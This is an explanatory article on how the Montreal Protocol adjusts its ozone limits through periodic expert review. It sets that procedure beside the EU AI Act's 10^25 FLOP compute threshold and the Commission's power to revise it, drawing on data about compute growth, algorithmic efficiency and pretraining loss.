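# Updating AI rules as capability grows, and how closely the proposals follow the ozone treaty

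## How does the ozone treaty change its limits as the science changes?

Rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often contain a number that becomes outdated as the technology changes. The number usually measures training compute, the total arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. Lawmakers choose a threshold based on what they know at the time. Developers may later get the same abilities from far less computing, or computing may become so cheap that harmless models exceed the threshold. The rule then no longer covers the right models until someone with the authority to change the threshold does so.

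The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits and phases out substances that damage the ozone layer, the band of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. It sets numerical limits and a timetable for reviewing the evidence, and it allows changes to the limits that bind every member without new ratification. Ratification is a state's formal consent to a treaty, which often needs a parliament's approval and can take years. The members have changed the limits this way in seven rounds since 1990. Several AI laws, expert bodies and draft treaties aim at a similar result. Some of them took climate institutions or ordinary regulatory practice as their model, so a resemblance to the ozone treaty does not prove that they were based on it.

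### The duty to look again

Article 6 requires the parties to assess the treaty's controls "beginning in 1990, and at least every four years thereafter", using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each assessment, they must convene panels of experts in those fields, which then have a year to report. This is the current wording, given in the Centre for International Law's *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). The original treaty, which Britain published in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), contained the same requirements. The first assessment was due only a year after the treaty entered into force on 1 January 1989.

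The article allows at most four years between assessments, and the parties are free to act sooner. The parties also make the assessment themselves, so even if a panel reports that a limit is far too weak, the limit stays the same until governments decide to change it.

Three panels do the expert work:

- The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the state of the ozone layer and the chemistry of the atmosphere.
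- The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers what ozone loss and the extra ultraviolet radiation do to people, other living things and materials.
- The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel covers substitutes: whether they exist, whether they work in a given use, and what they cost.

The parties set up the panels at their first meeting, in 1989, and have steered them closely since. *Decisions on establishment and organisation of assessment panels*, a list kept by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), includes decisions in which the parties chose areas of focus for the panels' 2014, 2018, 2022 and 2026 reports. Others cover narrower topics, including very short-lived substances, the continuing use of a fire-fighting gas in aircraft, and the idea of cooling the planet by injecting particles into the stratosphere.

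The technology panel draws on people who work in the industries that the treaty regulates. Birmpili (2018), writing in *Montreal Protocol at 30* from the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, counts thousands of products in 240 sectors that used the chemicals, from refrigerators and asthma inhalers to shoe soles. In the 1980s the alternatives either did not exist or looked too costly or unfeasible. An atmospheric chemist can tell governments how much chlorine the stratosphere can tolerate, but judging whether a refrigerator factory can switch coolants in four years takes an engineer from that trade. UNEP therefore recruited scores of experts from different industries, countries and employers, and the panel organised them into technical options committees, which at first matched the sectors using the chemicals.

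Some of these experts work for companies that gain or lose from the advice, which is an obvious drawback. The parties kept the industry experts, but adopted guidelines on disclosure of interests in 2006 and a code of conduct with rules on conflicts of interest in 2012.

### From a report to a binding limit

Article 2(9) lets the parties use the assessments to adjust the limits on substances the treaty already controls. An adjustment binds all parties without new ratification.

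The parties can adjust two sorts of number. One is the limit itself, meaning how much of a substance a party may produce or consume, and by when. (Consumption here means production plus imports minus exports.) The other is the weight that the treaty gives to each substance when it adds different chemicals together. Every controlled substance that harms ozone has an ozone-depleting potential, a figure for how much damage a given mass of it does, and Article 3 uses it like this:

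*calculated level = the sum, over all substances in a group, of (tonnes × ozone-depleting potential)*

In 1995, for example, the parties lowered the weight for methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6, so a thousand tonnes counted as 600 instead of 700. When several chemicals share a limit, changing the weight of one changes how much of the others is allowed, even if the limit itself stays the same.

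The procedure begins with a written proposal, which the secretariat must send to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must make every effort to agree by consensus and may vote only "as a last resort", if those efforts fail. After adoption, the depositary, the UN official who keeps the treaty's records, notifies every party. The new limits become law six months after that notice unless the decision sets another date.

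The Centre for International Law text gives a party that dislikes the result few options. Article 2(9) has no clause letting a state opt out of a new obligation, as some treaties do, and Article 18 forbids reservations, the statements states use to exclude parts of a treaty when they join. A party can withdraw only after four years under the limits on CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, the main group of ozone-destroying chemicals), and its withdrawal takes effect a year after it gives notice. States that join late take on the limits in force on the day they join. Any party may adopt stricter measures than the treaty requires.

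Adjustments also bind parties that do not attend the meeting. Representatives of 144 parties attended the 2018 meeting in Quito, which adopted the most recent adjustments, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *30th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2018). The treaty had 197 parties that year, and the 53 that sent nobody became subject to the new rules on the same day as the rest.

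If the panels take their full year and the notice periods before and after the meeting take six months each, a new limit becomes binding two years after the experts are convened, not counting time for drafting or paperwork. The period from adoption to legal force has tended to run a little over six months. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that the Copenhagen adjustments of November 1992 entered into force on 22 September 1993. The depositary's notice for the 1995 round, the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995), gives these dates: adoption on 7 December 1995, notification on 5 February 1996, and legal force for all parties on 5 August 1996, eight months after adoption, apart from one change with its own date.

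### Who can outvote whom

The fallback vote has had two versions. In 1987, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, and the parties in favor had to account for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the controlled substances. A few large consumers that together accounted for more than half of that consumption could therefore block a change, no matter how many smaller consumers supported it.

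The original treaty contained another weighted vote, which worked in the opposite direction. It scheduled a 50 per cent cut in CFCs for 1998, which would happen automatically unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise.

At their 1990 meeting in London, the parties dropped the consumption test for adjustments. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) instead requires the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries under Article 5 and a majority of the other parties. Article 5 covers developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled substances per person and lets them meet the limits later, in most cases by ten years.

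If 150 parties vote, 110 of them developing (Article 5) countries and 40 industrialised, a proposal needs 100 votes overall, including at least 56 from the developing countries and at least 21 from the industrialised ones. Twenty industrialised states can therefore block it. With these proportions, any proposal that gets 100 votes already has a developing-country majority, because at most 40 of those votes can come from industrialised states and at least 60 must come from developing countries. Only the requirement for an industrialised majority, which protects the smaller group, adds a further constraint. In a smaller treaty with more rich members than poor ones, the requirement for a developing-country majority would add the constraint instead.

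UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that, at the time of the London meeting, the 60 existing parties made and used over 90 per cent of the chemicals, but a hundred UN member states had yet to join. China and India attended without being parties. Developing countries at the meeting asked for the money and technology they would need to meet the deadlines, and the amendment that changed the voting rule also created a fund to pay the extra costs of compliance. The report does not describe the new voting rule as a concession to get developing countries to join, but a country with low consumption and plans to industrialise would have had an obvious reason to dislike the old one.

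### Where adjustment stops

Article 2(9) applies only to substances already in the treaty's annexes. To add a new substance, the parties must use Article 2(10), which requires them to follow the amendment procedure of the Vienna Convention, the 1985 framework treaty on the ozone layer. An amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

The boundary between adjusting limits and adding substances was less clear in 1987. The original Article 2(10) also referred to the Vienna Convention, but a second paragraph provided that a decision to add a substance would take effect once two-thirds of the parties present and voting had accepted it. On its face, this came close to letting a vote extend the treaty to new chemicals. Governments deleted the paragraph in the London Amendment to keep new substances outside the power to adjust, which they used heavily at the same meeting.

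The Kigali Amendment of 2016 is an example of the slower route. It controls hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which industry adopted largely to replace the chemicals that the treaty was phasing out. HFCs do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. An adjustment could not cover them, so the parties adopted the new controls under the Vienna Convention's amendment article, as the European Commission's *Annex to the Council Decision on the conclusion of the agreement* (2017) sets out. Birmpili describes six years of discussions and a further year of formal negotiations before adoption. The amendment then needed 20 ratifications to enter into force on 1 January 2019, more than two years after Kigali. When Birmpili wrote, 23 of the 197 parties had ratified it. The Quito adjustments, by comparison, became binding on every party a little over seven months after adoption.

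Amendments can leave a treaty's members bound by different rules. *Treaty amendment procedures*, a survey of environmental agreements, describes "differentiated bundles of obligations", with some states following the new text and others the old. The Montreal Protocol counters this with trade rules. A state that has not accepted the controls on a substance counts as a non-party for that substance, and the parties must ban trade in the substance with that state unless they find that the state complies with the controls anyway.

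Once the treaty covers a substance, the parties can use the quick procedure to change its limits too. The HFC schedule starts at 90 per cent of a baseline in 2019 for most industrialised parties and falls to 15 per cent from 2036, and the parties can adjust those figures under Article 2(9). Adjustments are "binding on all parties" except those that never ratified the amendment covering the substance, since they have no limit to adjust. When the parties tightened the rules on carbon tetrachloride in 1992, the new dates bound only the states that had ratified the London Amendment.

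### CFCs: from half to nothing

The treaty first targeted CFCs. Its 1987 text capped each industrialised party's CFC consumption at its 1986 level, then at 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998.

At the London meeting, Mustafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, told delegates that expert committees now accepted that halving output would not save the ozone layer. Even if all production stopped at once, he said, the hole over Antarctica would take 80 years to close. The head of the World Meteorological Organization reported that an assessment made in 1988 and 1989 had confirmed CFCs as the cause of the Antarctic losses and had found ozone declining over the middle latitudes of both hemispheres, where most people live.

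Scientific findings showed which way the limits should move, and governments negotiated the dates. Many industrialised countries wanted CFCs gone by 1997, but the parties settled on 2000 at their 1990 meeting, with cuts to 50 per cent in 1995 and 15 per cent in 1997. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London at the Second Meeting* (1990) also committed them to review the schedule in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating" it. That review led to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting* (1992), which lowered the limit to 25 per cent in 1994 and zero in 1996, except for uses the parties agree are essential.

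Set side by side, the three schedules allowed an industrialised party the following consumption, as a percentage of its 1986 level:

| Year | 1987 text | After London (1990) | After Copenhagen (1992) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 100, then 80 from July | 100 | 100 |
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1998 | 80, then 50 from July | 15 | 0 |
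| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving exemptions aside, a country that used 100,000 tonnes in 1986 could use 575,000 tonnes over the eight years under the first schedule, 345,000 under the London schedule and 150,000 under the Copenhagen one. Countries at the two meetings cut the original total by nearly three-quarters by replacing paragraphs in an existing article of the treaty.

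The limits in the London column are looser than the 1987 limits for a year and a half. The parties removed the 20 per cent cut due in July 1993 and kept the freeze until 1995, in exchange for much deeper cuts afterwards. At Copenhagen, they closed the gap for 1994.

A 1995 adjustment confirmed that developing countries could follow the London schedule with a ten-year delay instead of the Copenhagen dates. This gave them until 2010 to phase out CFCs.

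### HCFCs: from 3.1 to 2.8

The second case is a much smaller edit. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons, or HCFCs, do less harm to ozone than CFCs, and industry used them as stopgap replacements. The Copenhagen meeting of 1992 brought them under control with a cap based on each party's past consumption. Two days later, a British minister told Parliament that the cap would equal a party's 1989 HCFC consumption plus 3.1 per cent of its 1989 CFC consumption (Hansard, 1992). The CFC portion left some room for HCFCs to replace CFCs. The minister said the cap would start in 1995, but the treaty text gives 1996.

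Three years later the parties decided that this left too much room. The whole change to the cap consists of an instruction to replace the words "three point one" with "two point eight". As a formula:

*cap = r × (CFC consumption in 1989) + (HCFC consumption in 1989), with r going from 0.031 to 0.028*

For a party that used 100,000 tonnes of CFCs and 2,000 tonnes of HCFCs in 1989, both weighted for ozone damage, the cap would fall from 5,100 tonnes to 4,800, or by about 6 per cent. The later limits would fall too, because the treaty sets them as percentages of the cap. The 2004 limit, 65 per cent of the cap, would drop from 3,315 tonnes to 3,120 without anyone rewriting it.

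The cap took effect on 1 January 1996. A change to it became law that August, and no country had to ratify the change.

### Seven rounds, one of them looser

The Ozone Secretariat's own list, UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, shows seven rounds. The table gives the main changes in each.

| Round | Main changes |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | End date of 2000 for CFCs and for halons, a group of fire-fighting chemicals |
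| Copenhagen, 1992 | CFCs brought forward to 1996, halons to 1994 |
| Vienna, 1995 | HCFC cap lowered; end dates of 2010 for methyl bromide in industrialised countries and 2040 for HCFCs in developing ones |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide brought forward to 2005, with an end date of 2015 for developing countries |
| Beijing, 1999 | Falling limits on the extra CFCs and other chemicals that producers could make to supply developing countries |
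| Montreal, 2007 | HCFC end date for developing countries brought forward from 2040 to 2030, with small exceptions |
| Quito, 2018 | More permitted uses for HCFCs after the phase-out dates |

Methyl bromide had the quickest revision after CFCs. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* set its phase-out for 2010, and the 1997 round moved the date to 2005 and added interim cuts starting in 1999. Revisions then became less frequent, with five rounds in the treaty's first eleven years and two in the next nineteen. This was partly because little remained to tighten. By 2018 the parties had phased out 99 per cent of the controlled ozone-depleting substances, according to Birmpili's figures.

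The Quito adjustments loosened the rules, an exception to the general direction. Industrialised countries had to stop using HCFCs in 2020, except for an allowance of 0.5 per cent of their baseline, which they could use until 2030 only to service old refrigerators and air conditioners. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties* kept the allowance at 0.5 per cent but extended it to the servicing of fire-protection equipment, solvents for making rocket engines, and aerosols for treating burns. It also added a power to exempt essential uses from the zero limit, with no fixed ceiling on that exemption. Developing countries received matching changes for their own phase-out in 2030.

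The Quito round loosened the controls slightly, on expert advice. UNEP's *Decision XXX/2* justifies the change by citing the technology panel's finding that laboratories, fire-protection servicing and a few niche uses would still need HCFCs after 2020. The parties had planned in 2007 to consider such exemptions, and in the Quito decision they asked the panel to report in 2023 and 2027 on whether alternatives had become available. Article 2(9) does not restrict adjustments to cuts, so the same procedure can relax a limit as quickly as it can tighten one. The main safeguard in this case was a technology panel whose members know the uses in question.

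The parties to the Montreal Protocol seem never to have needed a vote to adopt an adjustment. The environmental news outlet Grist reports that they did not vote on anything until 2016. The first six rounds of adjustments came before then, and none took place in 2016. The text of the Quito decision records adoption under Article 2(9) without mentioning a vote. The voting clause still encourages agreement. "The only reason consensus works is because there is a threat of a vote," Melissa Blue Sky, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Grist. Under a pure consensus rule, a single government can hold out until the others offer it concessions. Under Article 2(9), two-thirds of the parties present can adopt an adjustment without that government's agreement, and the adjustment still binds it.

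## Why does a fixed compute threshold go out of date?

A compute threshold goes out of date even if the lawmakers who chose it got everything right, because every year developers can do more with 10^25 FLOP and more of them can afford that much. By contrast, the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol limits do not become more destructive over time. Methyl bromide itself had not changed when the parties lowered its weight in 1995.

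### Why regulators count operations

A developer can work out the figure before training starts. For the usual kind of language model, the rule of thumb is:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. A developer chooses both numbers when it plans the training run, so a regulator can attach duties to a model before it exists, which is too early to test it for dangerous abilities.

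Outsiders can estimate the figure too, though much less precisely. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps a large public database of AI models, uses parameter and token counts where developers publish them, and otherwise the number of chips and the length of the training run. Estimates it labels "confident" should be right to within a factor of 3, "likely" ones to within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones to within a factor of 30. If a model is near the threshold, even a "confident" estimate can't establish which side it falls on, so a regulator needs the developer's own records.

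Compute has also roughly tracked capability. Epoch AI tested this by estimating models' training compute from their scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, and comparing the estimates with the known figures. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. However, Epoch fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because older models needed more compute for the same score. It also did not use the method on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. One Chinese model, DeepSeek-V2, scored like a model trained with more than four times its compute.

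### Bigger runs put more models above the line

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 6. The largest run known to Epoch AI is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the record rose about 24-fold in the 28 months between their releases, or close to 4-fold a year, the bottom of the range. Developers now publish less about their runs, and there may be larger ones that outsiders don't know about.

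As the largest training runs grow, smaller runs grow too. Epoch AI lists 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, plus 22 that are probably below it but might not be. The list stops in mid-2025, so today's total must be higher. It counts each large model once, regardless of how many variants the developer later builds on it. Nine of the 33 are estimated at less than twice the threshold, including Inflection-2, Mistral Large and Huawei's Pangu Ultra. Grok 3, the largest, is estimated at 46 times the threshold. A rule based only on whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP treats Inflection-2 and Grok 3 alike.

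Forecasts for the next few years all show more models passing a fixed threshold, though they disagree on how fast the number will grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold tenfold would only delay the growth. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. Its 2030 figure is 61 in a cautious scenario, in which investment levels off, and 528 in an aggressive one. These counts include only models prominent enough for Epoch's database, and they leave out more models the further a threshold falls behind the frontier.

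### Better algorithms put capable models below it

The second kind of drift is harder to see because it involves models that a regulator never hears about. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations, through better model designs, data and training methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) measured performance by how well models predict text. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, the compute needed falls by a factor of nearly 3 a year. Some later estimates, based on benchmark scores, put that yearly factor several times higher.

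DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, was trained with less compute than the EU's threshold but beat the original GPT-4 on standard tests. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that makes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold and less than a sixth of the training compute of GPT-4, which was released 21 months earlier. An efficiency gain of 3 times a year would produce almost exactly that reduction from GPT-4's compute.

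### Both drifts at once

Suppose that a regulator sets the line at 10^25 FLOP when the largest run is also 10^25 FLOP. Frontier compute then grows by a factor *g* each year and efficiency by a factor *e*. After *t* years:

*largest run = g^t × the old line*

*compute needed for the capability the line once marked = (1 / e^t) × the old line*

With *g* = 5 and *e* = 3:

| Years after the line is set | Largest run (FLOP) | Compute needed for the original capability (FLOP) | Ratio between the two |
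|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 15 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 225 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3,375 |

Both inputs are uncertain. After three years, the largest run would be 64 to 216 times the old threshold under Epoch's range for *g*. Under the range from Ho and colleagues, the compute needed for the original capability would have fallen to between 1/6 and about 1/150 of that threshold.

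A single value of *e* also may not hold at every scale, because many improvements save little compute in small runs and a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which one technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. As the compute needed for an old capability shrinks, developers reach it with smaller runs, where the newest techniques help less. The third column of the table may therefore fall too fast in the later years.

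The two drifts call for opposite corrections. A regulator would have to multiply the threshold by about 5 every year to keep only the leading models above it, but divide it by about 3 every year to keep the original capability above it. After two years, the EU's threshold would be 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP under the first policy and 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP under the second. The European Commission has the power to change the threshold, but it would still have to decide which way to move it. A formula tied to the largest run to date would automatically make the first correction but not the second.

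Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. If it is meant to guard against unknown dangers from models more capable than any before, it should rise with the frontier. If it is meant to guard against a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, it should come down, because that ability is just as dangerous in a model trained with less compute.

### What the count leaves out

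In the example so far, we have assumed that a model's capability is fixed once training ends, which was a fair approximation in 2023. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which use extra computing on each question, and none of that computing counts as training. The frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had been rising by 6 points a year for models without this ability. Since their release, according to Epoch AI, the frontier score has risen by 14 points a year.

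In the same months, Epoch AI notes, developers also began to rely more heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts. These operations count towards the training total, but they can add far more capability per operation than further text prediction. Regulators use training compute to identify the most capable models, yet OpenAI's flagship GPT-5 used less of it than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes this to OpenAI's focus on the later stages of training on a smaller model.

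Distillation can also keep a capable model below the threshold. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model gains part of the large one's ability. The compute counted for the small model stays low unless the rule includes the operations used to produce those answers.

People also build software around a finished model so that it can run code, search the web, keep notes and try again after a failure. This agent tooling adds nothing to training compute. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures but not on a fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This hints at how much tooling may matter, but Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on such restricted conditions, so the result does not isolate the effect of tools.

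### Is pretraining loss a better gauge?

In November 2026 OpenAI published a different measure of progress. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen:

*loss = the average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)*

This quantity is also called log-perplexity, and lower values are better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use it to compare models and to inform shared safety standards. He released OpenAI's own figures as a first step.

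METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the figures two days later. The figures cover 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast. If the figures use natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the correct next token had been growing by 2 per cent a year and is now growing by 17 per cent.

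The exact multiple depends on how one draws the lines. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, gives a range of 4 to 10. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear.

If better algorithms account for most of the change, *e* has gone up and the table above understates how fast the compute needed for old capabilities is falling. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous commenter, suggests instead that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and computing power at once. If so, the steep line shows a company catching up and shouldn't be extended far into the future. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement, though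 Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), which reports his suggestion, doubts it. The loss figures alone cannot show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

The mismatch between loss and capability is easier to show. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss on OpenAI's chart, though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later, after a great deal of progress. GPT-4o and o3 also have similar loss, but their capability scores are 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Techkoll reports the reverse in 2026, when loss began to fall steeply but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own showed a matching break. METR researchers have suggested that models also differ in how well they use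 long outputs, which would affect benchmark scores but not loss.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much models improve in ways that loss does not capture. He took 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted their scores on Epoch's index to the pretrained model's loss and the release date. With loss held constant, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the best open models. He does not know whether the same holds for the leading closed models.

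One advantage of loss over compute is that it falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain, so a regulator can see the change, while the operation count stays the same. But a developer could distort it. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be as capable as any other. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. A limit on pretraining would give developers a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which, according to Lorica's account of Anthropic's view, has safety problems of its own.

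### The 2024 argument, two years on

Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so the kind of thresholds governments were adopting would probably fail to reduce risk. One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters. By the next year, much smaller models were outperforming it, including the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Comparing the models by size slightly overstates her point, because Llama 3 8B has about a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but learned from far more text, so by the rule of thumb it used about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold reduction in under a year is still faster than the estimate from Ho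 and colleagues would predict.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a more modest use. They accepted that compute is a crude proxy for risk and said that it should not by itself decide which safety measures a developer must take. They proposed using it to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and thought it the best measure available for that purpose because it is easy to calculate, known in advance, hard to evade and open to outside checks. It is acceptable for a first filter to flag some harmless models, because the closer look will clear them.

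Much of what has happened since then supports Hooker's account of the technology. Reasoning models gained capability at run time, GPT-5 took less training compute than the model before it, and for years loss and capability did not move together. But training runs at the frontier kept growing about fivefold a year, and developers with the largest runs still far exceed 10^25 FLOP. The threshold identifies those developers about as well as Heim and Koessler said it would. It is a much weaker reason to exempt other developers, because a model better than GPT-4 was already below the threshold by the end of 2024.

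## How can the EU change its compute threshold, and has it done so?

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the 10^25 threshold without passing a new law. It has had that power since 1 August 2024 and has not used it, although France, Germany and some AI researchers have asked for a revision. The Commission can also place a model in the AI Act's strictest category whatever its training compute, and a company can argue that its model does not belong there. Both procedures require staff and evidence, and they matter more as the threshold becomes outdated.

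### What the number decides

The Act gives some basic duties to every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market. Providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

A model belongs in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. That is hard to judge, so *Article 51* presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Mistral Large, which Epoch AI puts above the threshold but at less than twice it, is in the category unless its French developer persuades the Commission otherwise. DeepSeek-V3 is at about a third of the threshold, so it is outside the category unless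 its capabilities or impact qualify it.

| How a model enters the category | Who acts first | How the provider can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Its training took more than 10^25 FLOP | The provider, by notifying the Commission | Argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk |
| Evaluations, indicators or benchmarks show high-impact capabilities | The provider, by notifying the Commission | Argue in the notification that the model poses no systemic risk |
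| The Commission designates it | The Commission, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel | Ask for a reassessment after six months, with new reasons |

The capability test in the middle row applies at any amount of compute. However, Article 51 gives a number only for the compute test and names no capability benchmark or score, so a company whose model is below 10^25 FLOP has no clear point at which it must report itself.

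### Three months to change it

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to "reflect the state of the art", and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators. It lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as developments that might call for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, while cheaper computing is a reason to raise it.

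The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, a measure that amends or supplements parts of an EU law that the lawmakers regarded as non-essential. It could replace 10^25 with another number or add a benchmark score alongside it. It would have to propose a new law to change the duties that come with the category. The ozone treaty similarly distinguishes adjusting a limit from adding a substance.

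Article 97 governs the procedure. Its current wording is in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026. After adopting a delegated act, the Commission notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit. Either can stop the act by objecting within three months, but neither can rewrite it. Either can also extend that period by another three months. The act can enter into force sooner if both say early that they will not object.

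The Parliament can object by a majority of all its members, and the Council by a qualified majority of governments. France and Germany therefore cannot block a new threshold by themselves. They also cannot force one, because only the Commission can adopt the act.

If the Commission notifies a new threshold on 1 January, the threshold could apply from 1 April, or from 1 July if the Parliament or the Council asks for more time. If frontier training runs grow fivefold a year, the largest run would grow by a factor of 1.5 in three months and 2.2 in six, which a sensible regulator could allow for in advance. At the same rate, the largest run would have grown more than fortyfold in the 28 months since the Commission received the power to change the threshold. Nearly all of the delay has come before the formal procedure, in deciding whether to act.

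The Act sets no timetable for deciding whether to change the threshold, so the Commission can leave it as it is for as long as it considers a change unnecessary. The ozone treaty, by contrast, requires its parties to assess their controls at least every four years.

The Commission's power to change the threshold lasts five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on its use of the power at least nine months before the period ends, so by about the start of November 2028. The power then renews automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council objects at least three months before the period ends. Either of them can also revoke the power at any time. Revoking it leaves existing delegated acts in force, including any that changed the threshold.

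### The July 2026 law left Article 51 alone

The Digital Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, did not change the compute threshold, though it was an obvious opportunity to do so. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, added new prohibitions and gave more powers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It amended Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them, so Articles 51 and 52 keep their original wording. Article 68 on the scientific panel, Article 90 on its alerts and Annex XIII on designation are also unchanged.

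The omnibus replaced three paragraphs of Article 97 because it created two new delegated powers that the article had to list. The new paragraphs restate the power under Article 51(3), with the same five-year term and start date. Parliament and the governments thus confirmed in 2026 that the Commission may change the threshold, and left the decision to it.

The Commission published its omnibus proposal on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The final law is dated 8 July 2026, less than eight months later. When the institutions agree that something is urgent, ordinary EU legislation can be almost as quick as a delegated act with the full six months of scrutiny.

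### Arguing a model out

*Article 52*, on the European Commission's help site for the Act, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. The duty can therefore arise before training is finished.

When notifying the Commission, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider must prove this. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it must reject them, and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

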